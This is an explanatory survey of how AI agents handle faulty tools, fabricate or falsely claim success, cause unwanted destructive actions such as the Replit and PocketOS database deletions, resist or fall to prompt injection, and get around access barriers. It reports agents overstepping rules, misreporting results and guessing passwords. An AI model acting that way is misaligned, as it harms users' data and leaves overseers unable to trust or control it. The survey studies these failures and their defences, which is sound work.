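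Progress is clearest on the hardest tasks. Snorkel AI reported that the leading models' average pass rate on them was below 1% in June. Opus 5.5 later passed 15.8%, while GPT-5.5 passed 2.6%. Those percentages are consistent with six tasks and one task out of 38, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change the results considerably. On a newer version of the whole test, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%.

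### Which failures newer models reduced

OpenAI and Anthropic both report progress on some of the failures that XLANG Lab found. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a user's new message as a new goal and dropped the original request or its constraints. The company says Astra adds the new requirement to the old ones, fills routine gaps from context, and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, Astra can also keep notes outside the context window and search earlier parts of its work. This directly addresses the loss of details from compressed reasoning, such as the allowances in the expense claim.

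Anthropic's tests found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic and OpenAI are both describing their own products, and their observations don't come from repeating XLANG Lab's analysis. The observations are consistent with the higher completion rates but don't show how much each improvement contributed. OpenAI's account is about messages from the user, whereas the purchase-order task requires the agent to notice a message in a team chat that nobody has told it to watch.

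## 2024 to 2026: what models do when a tool returns something wrong

Most tests of tool use measure whether an agent picks a suitable tool, writes a valid call and finishes the job, on the assumption that the tool's output is correct. In real use, a search engine may return last year's price, a database query may stop halfway through a table, and a program may contain a bug. The agent then has to notice the problem, or at least avoid presenting the result as fact.

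In 2024, Jimin Sun and colleagues gave models a deliberately faulty calculator. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the models often accepted its wrong answers. A short disclaimer in the prompt helped them detect more of the errors. However, they only had to accept or reject a result, while an agent in the middle of a job has to suspect an error without being asked to check.

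### Error messages and silent errors

The calculator in the order-sheet example could fail in either of these ways:

```
{ "error": "timeout after 30 seconds" }

{ "result": 197752382 }
```

After the timeout message, the agent clearly has no product to report. The number is a silent error because it has the right format and a believable size, even though it is 5% higher than the true product, 188,335,602.

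Kraishan measured how much an error message affects whether agents notice a problem with a tool's result. Six models worked on 24 tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel, in 1,920 trials. In most trials the harness interfered with one tool call. A judge model, which was not told whether anything had gone wrong, then read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

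| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout message | 91.6% |
| Message that the tool no longer exists | 91.2% |
| Message that an input has the wrong name | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value, no message | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

The agents also reported problems in about a quarter of the trials where the call had worked, so the wrong values account for only about 32 points of the 58.8%. The three error messages require different responses (trying again, finding another tool or rewriting the call), yet agents noticed them equally often. This suggests that agents react more to whether there is an error message than to what the return contains.

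Checking the final state of files and accounts can miss the damage when a tool returns a wrong value without reporting an error. In runs with a wrong value, the final state matched that of a normal run 60.4% of the time. Two normal runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so the wrong value hardly affected the final state. Often the agent only read the value and passed it on, so the user got a wrong figure even though the database was correct.

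### Three tools with false returns

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of silent errors. It reports tests of 14 models with three tools whose outputs the researchers had altered.

For web search, the models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. The plausible false answers were real names or values that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right one. For a question about the current German chancellor, for example, the results named a former one, Olaf Scholz.

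The second tool was a sub-agent, another model that does part of an agent's job and reports back. It supplied five-sentence summaries of papers and novels, and Yang and colleagues had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, described that design as using convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

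For code, the models had to solve 300 arithmetic problems in Python. Their programs ran normally, but the harness then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half the problems it also reversed the sign.

Yang and colleagues calculated two rates:

```
adoption rate = runs in which the final answer uses the false content
                ÷ runs in which a tool returned the false content

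override rate = the adoption rate on those questions that the model
                gets right without the tool in at least 2 of 3 attempts
```

The averages for plausible false content were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

When search results were altered, models abandoned more than half of the answers they could get right on their own. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a search.

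Models adopted wrong results less often when the results were less plausible. They adopted the wrong answer 12.6% of the time when the search results answered an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, and 36.9% of the time when the results gave invented names or impossible numbers. In the code tests, they adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They also adopted 13.0% of wrong sums and 57.1% of wrong logarithms, which are much harder to estimate without a tool.

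A model that rejected wrong results from one tool did not necessarily reject them from another. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, adopted 4.9% of the wrong code results and 67.7% of the false search results. GPT-5.4 nano could solve 93.6% of the arithmetic problems alone, but it gave up the correct answer on 60.2% of those problems when the tool returned a wrong number.

Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also tried four larger ones on 90 of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer in 48.9% to 59.3% of cases, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. Ninety questions are too few to rank the four, but the results show that the problem isn't limited to small models. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may do better.

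### When trusting the tool makes sense

A model should usually trust its tools, because it uses them for things it doesn't know or can't calculate reliably. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly from memory, a tool is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 questions, only the tool is right on 1,485 and only the model is right on 85. When exactly one of them is right, it is the tool about 95% of the time. In the tests with false returns, the tool was always wrong, so trusting it looked like a worse habit than it usually is.

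The override rate addresses part of this objection because it excludes questions where the model needed the tool. But it doesn't show that the model had good reason to prefer its own answer. For example, a model that recalls the right chancellor can't rule out an election since its training ended. In the code tests, the prompt also told the models to use the tool to solve the problem.

That instruction may have mattered a great deal. Six models adopted a wrong number in 40.2% of cases when it came from the tool, but in only 1.8% when the user stated the same number. Yang and colleagues caution that the two set-ups also differed in other ways, but the models were clearly able to reject these numbers. For search, the source made little difference, with adoption rates of 75.4% for the tool and 77.4% for the user.

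One of the highest override rates in the study, 91.9%, is weak evidence of bad judgment. It comes from multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read. On their own, the models got 40.3% of these four-option questions right, so some of the correct answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses. Following the sub-agent's report was reasonable.

The objection doesn't justify agents naming "11" as a chancellor. When code returned a number more than twice or less than half the correct one, models still gave up 22.7% of the answers they could get right without the tool, which is also hard to defend. An agent that trusts a tool can still tell the user about a conflict.

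### The right answer in the reasoning and the wrong one in the reply

Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the replies that repeated false content included a warning about it. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%.

Yang and colleagues examined the full reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a wrong code result. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of those runs and the correct value in 73.0%, but none of its 355 replies to the user contained a warning. The figures for the larger model were 96.0% and 64.2%, and 12 of its 173 replies contained a warning.

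GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and often no summary at all. The two GPT models' summaries rarely mentioned a conflict, but the models may have detected conflicts that the summaries left out.

Yang and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of three of the models just after the first code result arrived and trained a simple classifier on it. The classifier separated false returns from correct ones almost perfectly, even though it used only runs in which the model had accepted the return. This difference in internal activity often didn't affect the model's answer.

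### Two faulty tools in one task

When a task needs two tools, an agent has to avoid being misled by either one. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required looking up a fact about literature, finding the matching value in a table and doing a calculation with it. Agents using search and code solved 98.4% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results, and 19.8% when both returned false ones.

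This is roughly what independent errors would produce. The agents adopted the false fact 62.6% of the time and the false calculation 52.7% of the time. If the two errors were independent, an agent would avoid both in about 18% of tasks (0.374 × 0.473). Even rare silent errors can add up in a job with hundreds of calls.

### Why a second look can fail

The value of checking a doubtful result depends on what the check returns. Tao and Yin (2026) found this in *When Tools Silently Lie*, using ToxicBench, a test of data analysis. Their agents answer questions about tables that usually have fewer than a dozen rows. The harness changes what a tool returns but not the table itself, so the table still contains the correct answer.

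In one task, the agent has to find the shop with the highest revenue. The tool should return Store B with $450,000, but the agent receives Store A with the same amount. The amount is correct, so checking whether it is plausible doesn't reveal the error. The agent has to go back to the rows to see which shop earned it.

Tao and Yin ran 118 such tasks with a GPT model in three harnesses. The success rate fell from 92–99% when the tools returned correct results to 59–67% when the results were altered.

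They then tried several kinds of second look with Claude Haiku 4.5. In these tests the harness altered only the first suitable return:

| Method | Success with an altered return |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Second attempt, without seeing the first answer | 100% |
| Second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same, plus a checklist of likely errors | 97% |

Surprisingly, starting again did best. Tao and Yin suggest that seeing the earlier answer can focus a check but can also bias it. However, the scoring software accounted for part of the difference. When people graded 20 of the tasks, the score for checking the first answer rose from 80% to 100%, the same as for starting again. The results are better evidence that a second attempt helps than that one kind of second attempt is better than another. A second attempt also took about twice as long.

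The second attempt worked because the tool no longer returned the wrong result. In a controlled test, Tao and Yin chose what evidence agents would find on their second attempt. When the evidence was correct, agents that started again succeeded in all 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work succeeded in 47 of 48. When the evidence repeated the original error, neither method succeeded in 48 runs.

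In a larger set of 1,572 runs, the harness could also alter later tool returns. Tao and Yin found 101 runs in which an agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned altered evidence.

A program with a bug, or a database with an outdated entry, will normally give the same wrong answer twice, and the agreement looks like confirmation. If two independent sources are each wrong 2% of the time, both are wrong only 0.04% of the time. Checking the same source twice leaves the chance of error at 2%. A useful check therefore has to get the answer in a different way, such as by reading the original rows after running a query on them.

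### Answers built on failed calls

Most tests so far concern wrong results that look successful. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared these with open failures. It tested four models on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Each task had another way to reach the answer.

A judge model classified the results of 2,100 runs as correct answers, fabrications (wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact) or honest failures, in which the agent either reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

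| Model | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many tasks right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate does not predict what it will do when it fails.

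The kind of fault mattered even more than the model. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% ended in fabrication. In one case, an agent that was asked for total revenue received half the rows and reported $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, because the agent correctly added up everything it had received, but the effect on the user is the same as if it had invented the number.

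Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in three ways to confirm that the content of the tool's response caused the fabrication. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty but valid result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

When a fault was lasting, agents that retried the visibly failing call three or more times made up answers in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried it once or not at all. When a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, agents hardly ever repeated the call, because they had no sign that it had failed.

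Losing a tool altogether was the only fault in Kraishan's tests that clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Agents noticed it as often as they noticed the other error messages, but noticing a failure doesn't help much if there is no other way to do the job.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning protects against these mistakes. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with no change in correct answers. The reasoning versions of two Qwen models also adopted fewer plausible but false tool results than the ordinary versions. But Kraishan found that reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. This is probably because Kraishan counted only problems the agent mentioned in its messages. The Qwen traces show that a model can question a result in its reasoning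 without mentioning the doubt in its reply.

### Admitting that a step failed

An agent can claim success even after a clear error message. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested this by showing models a request and a failed tool call, such as a web page that failed to load or a test program that crashed, then asking for the final reply. The models could not try again, so the experiment measured only whether their replies matched the evidence.

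Across six models, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that had not happened, and 28.3% contained details the model had no access to. These averages depend heavily on the mix of requests. Only a fifth were neutral, and the rest pressured the model in some way. In the first three models tested, false claims were close to zero for neutral requests, urgent ones and ones that hinted at an expected answer. When the request forced a choice between fixed answers, the rate was 85.0%. Most of the remaining false claims came from requests to hide the failure. Models can report a failed step honestly, but they are much less likely to do so when the request doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

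Sometimes the right response is to stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is feasible, and the other has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask a question. To separate restraint from general ability, they also calculated how often a model stopped correctly in pairs where it had completed the feasible task.

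The results again depend on how obvious the problem is. When a necessary tool failed, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in 96.2% of such pairs and GPT-5 in all of them. When tools returned conflicting evidence, the rates fell to 52.5% and 37.7%, and none of the 17 models did better than Opus 4.7. In one such task, a file's details gave its version as 2024, while the official register listed 2025. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had already given the agent the decisive evidence.

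### How far the remedies help

Several of these researchers also tested ways to reduce the errors. The rows of this table measure different things, so the table shows the effect of each remedy but not which is best:

| Remedy | Tested by | Error measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify | Yang and colleagues | False search content adopted | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| Instruction to verify | Yang and colleagues | False code output adopted | 40.2% | 30.4% |
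| "Low reliability" label | Yang and colleagues | False search content adopted | 75.4% | 70.3% |
| Further training of Qwen3-30B | Yang and colleagues | False search content adopted | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| Second model with code checks | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Reply with four fixed headings | Zhu and colleagues | False claims of success | 22.8% | 0.8% |

The instruction to verify asked the model to make one clearly different check whenever a tool's result conflicted with its prior knowledge. This barely reduced accuracy when the tools were correct. An instruction to compare every result with prior knowledge reduced the adoption of false search content further, to 67.6%, but it also led models to discount good results, and their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

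The effect on search might be larger in practice, because the harness also put the false answer into the follow-up results, while on the real web a different query may lead to a correct source. In the code tests, a model always had a good way to check the tool. For example, it could have asked Python for 2 + 2 and received something other than 4, because the harness changed every number in the output.

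General reminders helped less. Kraishan told two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but they noticed about 60% of silent errors, the same as without the reminder. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but stayed at about 40% for partial data, because agents that hadn't detected the missing rows had no sign that the instruction applied.

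Reliability labels had a small effect, and only when the prompt told models to consider them. Even then, models adopted most of the false content marked "low". Their adoption rate was also nearly the same for results labelled Reuters (72.2%) and Reddit (72.0%). Labelling results by reliability also requires someone to know beforehand which ones are unreliable.

Training worked no better. Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3-30B pairs of answers and rewarded the one that resisted the false return. This lowered its adoption rate by 4.7 points, but also lowered its accuracy with correct returns by 1.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful resistance raised its adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%. These experiments used only a few hundred examples, so they don't show what a large developer could achieve. The team also tried adjusting the models' internal activity directly. A mild adjustment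 helped Qwen3-30B, but the strongest one cut its accuracy with correct returns from 100% to 10%.

The fixed headings worked best, but on an easier problem, since the model could already see that the tool had failed. For a crashed test program, such a reply might be:

```
STATUS:       not completed
EVIDENCE:     the test program crashed before any test ran
LIMITATION:   whether the software passes is unknown
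NEXT ACTION:  repair the test program and run it again
```

The share of useful replies also rose, from 74.9% to 98.8%. Zhu and colleagues didn't include any tasks where the tool worked, so it is unclear whether the format would make agents too reluctant to report real successes.

### Comparing the answer with the log

The second model in Kaynar and colleagues' test supervised the agent after an error and could suggest another approach. Ordinary code also checked the final answer against a log of everything the tools had returned. If none of the answer's main figures appeared in the log, the code sent the answer back for correction. It also recalculated totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent had received.

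Code did most of this final check because an earlier version that relied on a model's judgment had worked badly. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. With the new design, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but the share of tasks it got right fell by 5.7 percentage points. The supervision added about six model calls to a run in which the agent took 11 steps.

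Partial data remained the main weakness, with fabrication falling only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of these 324 runs, the second model never intervened because no error message had appeared. Comparison with the log can catch an invented or miscopied number, but it can't catch the mistake in the $32,000 total because the rows behind it do add up to $32,000. Finding that mistake would require a fact from outside the tool's output, such as the number of rows the table should contain.

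## 2025 to 2026: actions the user did not want

The damage an agent can do depends on which of its tools can write as well as read, and on whether anyone can undo what they do. A user can correct a wrong total in an agent's report, but a correction may come too late if the agent has deleted the table behind the total, emailed the figure to a customer or paid an invoice twice. A bank may return a payment, but nobody can take back an email the customer has already read. Deleted data can be recovered if a copy survives, and in two well-documented accidents the owners didn't know at first whether one had.

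### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was testing the AI agent of Replit, an online programming service. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent was instructed not to proceed without human approval. It ran database commands anyway and deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

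When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries came back empty. The model wrote this explanation afterwards, so it isn't good evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also said it had destroyed every version of the database, so Replit's rollback feature could not help. But the rollback worked, according to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback reverses database changes. Although the agent reported the deletion correctly, a user who believed its claim about the rollback could have abandoned recoverable data.

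Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

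To run the deletion command, the agent needed a token, a code that lets a program use a service. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletion. The command took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups in the same volume. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them.

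Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records and calendars while drivers arrived to collect cars. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane wrote that nobody could limit what a Railway token could do. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disagreed on this one point, replying that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a token for a small job could destroy the business's data. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface carried them out at once. Railway has since added the delay there too.

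In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The title quotes the agent's report that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show, as Landymore (2026) describes in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. These cases don't show how often such losses happen, because nobody reports the jobs in which nothing was lost.

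### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection differs from those deletions, which no one wanted, because an attacker wants the agent to take the action. The attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

The attack is possible because a model receives instructions and data in the same text, whereas a spreadsheet's `SUM` function doesn't treat text in a cell as instructions. The harness labels which words came from the user and which from a tool, and training makes the model likely to treat the two differently. But a sentence on a web page can still influence what the model writes next, as a user's request would.

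Anthropic notes that instructions planted on a public page can affect any agent that reads them, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. The danger is greatest when an agent can both read private data and act for the user. Browser agents are especially exposed. According to Anthropic, any page, advertisement or embedded document could contain such instructions, and the agent can act on them by filling in forms, clicking and downloading.

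An agent can complete the user's task even when an attack on it succeeds. *SecPO*, a 2026 paper on training models to resist injections, examined 140 successful attacks. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task, so a check that looks only for the requested result would miss those attacks.

### How often the attacks work

Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 environments, with ten attempts by a professional attacker's method in each. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

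| Model | Successful attempts | Environments with a success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Auto mode adds two safeguards, and an attack has to get past both. One inspects tool returns for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Zero successful attacks in 129 environments is a very good result, but even if the environments were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%.

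For a comparison across companies, there is a benchmark built on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe. The security company Gray Swan ran it with model developers and with the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. In Anthropic's run, a single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time and against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. Within 15 attempts the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. If every attempt against Sol had had the same independent chance, 15 attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time:

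```
1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38
```

The lower figure suggests that Sol is easy to mislead in some situations and very hard in others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol within 15 attempts, on a larger set of these attacks. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the smaller set, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0% on that smaller set.

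Attacks on browser agents succeed much more often when the attacker can adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 browser tasks. Fixed attacks worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times, the rate rose to 30.66% for Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five.

Sonnet 5's 30.66% in *BrowseSafe++* is much higher than Anthropic's 0.93%, partly because Anthropic counted by attempt. Counted by environment, Anthropic's figure is 7%. *BrowseSafe++* also allowed many more attempts and included attacks that only changed the agent's answer. For attacks that had to change something in an application, Sonnet 5's rate was 7.90% and GPT-5.5's was 28.52%. These rates are more relevant to irreversible actions, and GPT-5.5's is still high.

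Older papers often report that attacks succeed 42% to 98% of the time. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) rewrote these papers' techniques by hand and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 multi-step attacks worked. Saban attributes the earlier high rates largely to software-optimised attack text, and notes that many of the models in those papers have since been retired. But the resistance was specific to browsing. When the same models worked as coding agents, hand-written attacks placed in files that teach an agent a skill succeeded in up to 100% of cases.

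Finished products can also fail even when their underlying models score well on tests. *Voluntary Servitude* (November 2026) tested browser agents that had to recommend a product after reading a page of reviews containing planted text. With the most effective kind of text, Copilot in Microsoft Edge chose the attacker's listing in all 20 trials, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. The harm from a bad recommendation is limited unless the agent is also allowed to buy the product.

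Prompt injection attacks are nonetheless succeeding less often. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen without safeguards worked 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The Decoder contrasts Anthropic's results with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be right, since a low success rate for known methods doesn't rule out a new method that works.

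### What the defences cost

An agent that does nothing is perfectly safe, so a defence has to be judged by the work it still allows. *AgentSys* (2026) compared several on the same set of tasks:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart | 64.78% | 59.85% |
| ProtectAI | Looks for planted instructions | 93.16% | 40.64% |
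| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading outside text | 100% | 29.97% |

CaMeL is safe because an email can supply a date for a step already in the plan but can't add a step. The same rule makes it restrictive. A user who asks the agent to do whatever the client's latest email requests needs that email to add steps, which the design is meant to prevent.

Permission rules can offer a better trade-off between security and completed work, depending on the application. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which uses a model to write narrow rules for each task and enforces them outside the agent. Average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but Progent required about 15 times as many model calls. In banking tasks, attack success fell from 19.0% to 1.9% with no loss of completed work. In office tasks, no attack had succeeded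 even without Progent, and using it reduced completed work from 56.3% to 28.5%.

Some recent designs use fewer tokens. *CapLite* (2026), made for agents that run on small models, let no attacks through and used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. But under attack, agents using it completed only about 29% of the users' tasks. Agents using Progent completed 40.6% but let 676 attacks through.

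*Kairos* (2026) holds back an agent's actions until it has checked them, and the share of user tasks completed during attacks rose from 59.8% to 69.5%. The method has a drawback when a later step needs the result of an action that is still on hold.

*LivePI* (2026) reports the least interference with ordinary work. Its two-layer check reviewed 0.89% of ordinary tool calls and blocked 0.11%, and it stopped every attack in the paper's tests. However, the researchers wrote seven of its rules for risks in their test environments, such as crypto wallets and firewall settings. A company would have to know its own risks equally well to expect the same result.

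### Going too far to finish the job

The PocketOS agent went beyond its task to remove an obstacle, without an attacker misleading it. OpenAI tests for this by starting a model just after it has run into a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations have low stakes, and users often want persistence. The model has to use context to tell useful persistence, such as trying another search engine when one fails, from unwanted persistence, such as trying another person's password.

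Anthropic found in its own offices that an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after an accidental logout. A near-final version, after its normal tool failed to fetch a page, used a command-line program against its instructions and didn't tell the user. Attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, or 100 per million. In 2026, several companies' models also entered real outside systems during security tests, and OpenAI tightened its controls after one case involving the AI company Hugging Face.

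OpenAI's September 2026 computer-use safety test covers unintended consequences more broadly, with tasks chosen to provoke them. The results are the percentage of tasks with an unwanted outcome, so lower is better:

| Model | Unwanted outcomes |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |

The test is OpenAI's own, so it is weaker evidence for Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 than an outside comparison would be. OpenAI ran all the models in the same simple harness, without the protections its users normally have, and it acknowledges that safeguards on the companies' servers still differed. The improvement from Sol to Astra is more convincing because it is large and both models come from the same company. The figures do not measure how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

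Auto-review, which lets a second model block risky commands, cut Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%, and it helped the weaker model far more.

### Limits outside the model

Both the Replit agent and the PocketOS agent had written rules against what they did. A rule in the context window makes an action less likely. A limit in the harness or the application makes it impossible by that route, whatever text the model has read. The usual limits stop different things:

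| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes and deletions in that application | Private data leaving through another tool, such as a browser |
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the job | Mistakes within the job, such as editing the wrong customer's record |
| A separate account for the agent | Use of the owner's other files and logins | Damage to anything people have shared with that account |
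| A spending cap | Losses above the cap | Wrong payments below it |
| A working copy | Damage to the original before someone accepts the changes | Errors the reviewer misses, and messages or payments, which have no copy |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | Steps the person rejects | Steps that nobody marked as irreversible |

These limits work only if they cover every route to the same action. At PocketOS, permission to read files also let an agent delete a database, because one of the files contained a token with broad powers. Railway now recommends its MCP connector, which uses short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects. Abdelwahab overstates the connector's safety in writing that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing.

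Spending caps have a similar gap. An agent with a cap of €200 a day can pay the same €40 invoice five times without exceeding it. The cap limits the loss, but preventing duplicate payments requires a separate check on whether the invoice has already been paid.

Working copies suit files, code and designs, where software can list the differences before anyone accepts them. When several people are involved, accepting the agent's copy can overwrite changes a colleague has made to the original since the copy was created. Delaying deletion gives similar protection without a copy, but only if someone notices in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a column of prices overwritten by an agent might go unnoticed for weeks, well beyond a 48-hour window.

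Confirmation is the main protection for emails and payments. OpenAI's system card reports unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user first:

| Unwanted outcome | Sol without | Sol with | Astra without | Astra with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
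| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths but did not reduce Astra's data leaks. A purchase is an obvious point to stop and ask, but an agent can disclose private data in the middle of an ordinary message. The policy is also an instruction, so it works only when the model recognises that it applies and follows it. A harness can enforce the pause by blocking a payment until the user clicks a button.

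Someone has to decide which steps need the user's approval. Deleting a storage volume clearly does. Moving a meeting is harder to judge, because the agent can move it back but the calendar may already have emailed forty people. Asking before every step would cover such cases but constantly interrupt the user, and it would protect the user only if they read the requests they approve.

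## 2022 to 2026: how people check work done through tools

An agent's closing message is a claim about the work, made by the same model that did it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked a browser agent for a Hawaiian pizza and two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

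To catch this, the participant needed evidence that had not passed through the model, such as the cart itself. For other tasks, the evidence might be a source page, a saved file or a figure from another source.

### References

From late 2022, search engines such as perplexity.ai and Bing Chat attached references to their answers, as WebGPT had done a year earlier. Readers can use these references to catch a false claim only if they open the cited page and compare it with the answer.

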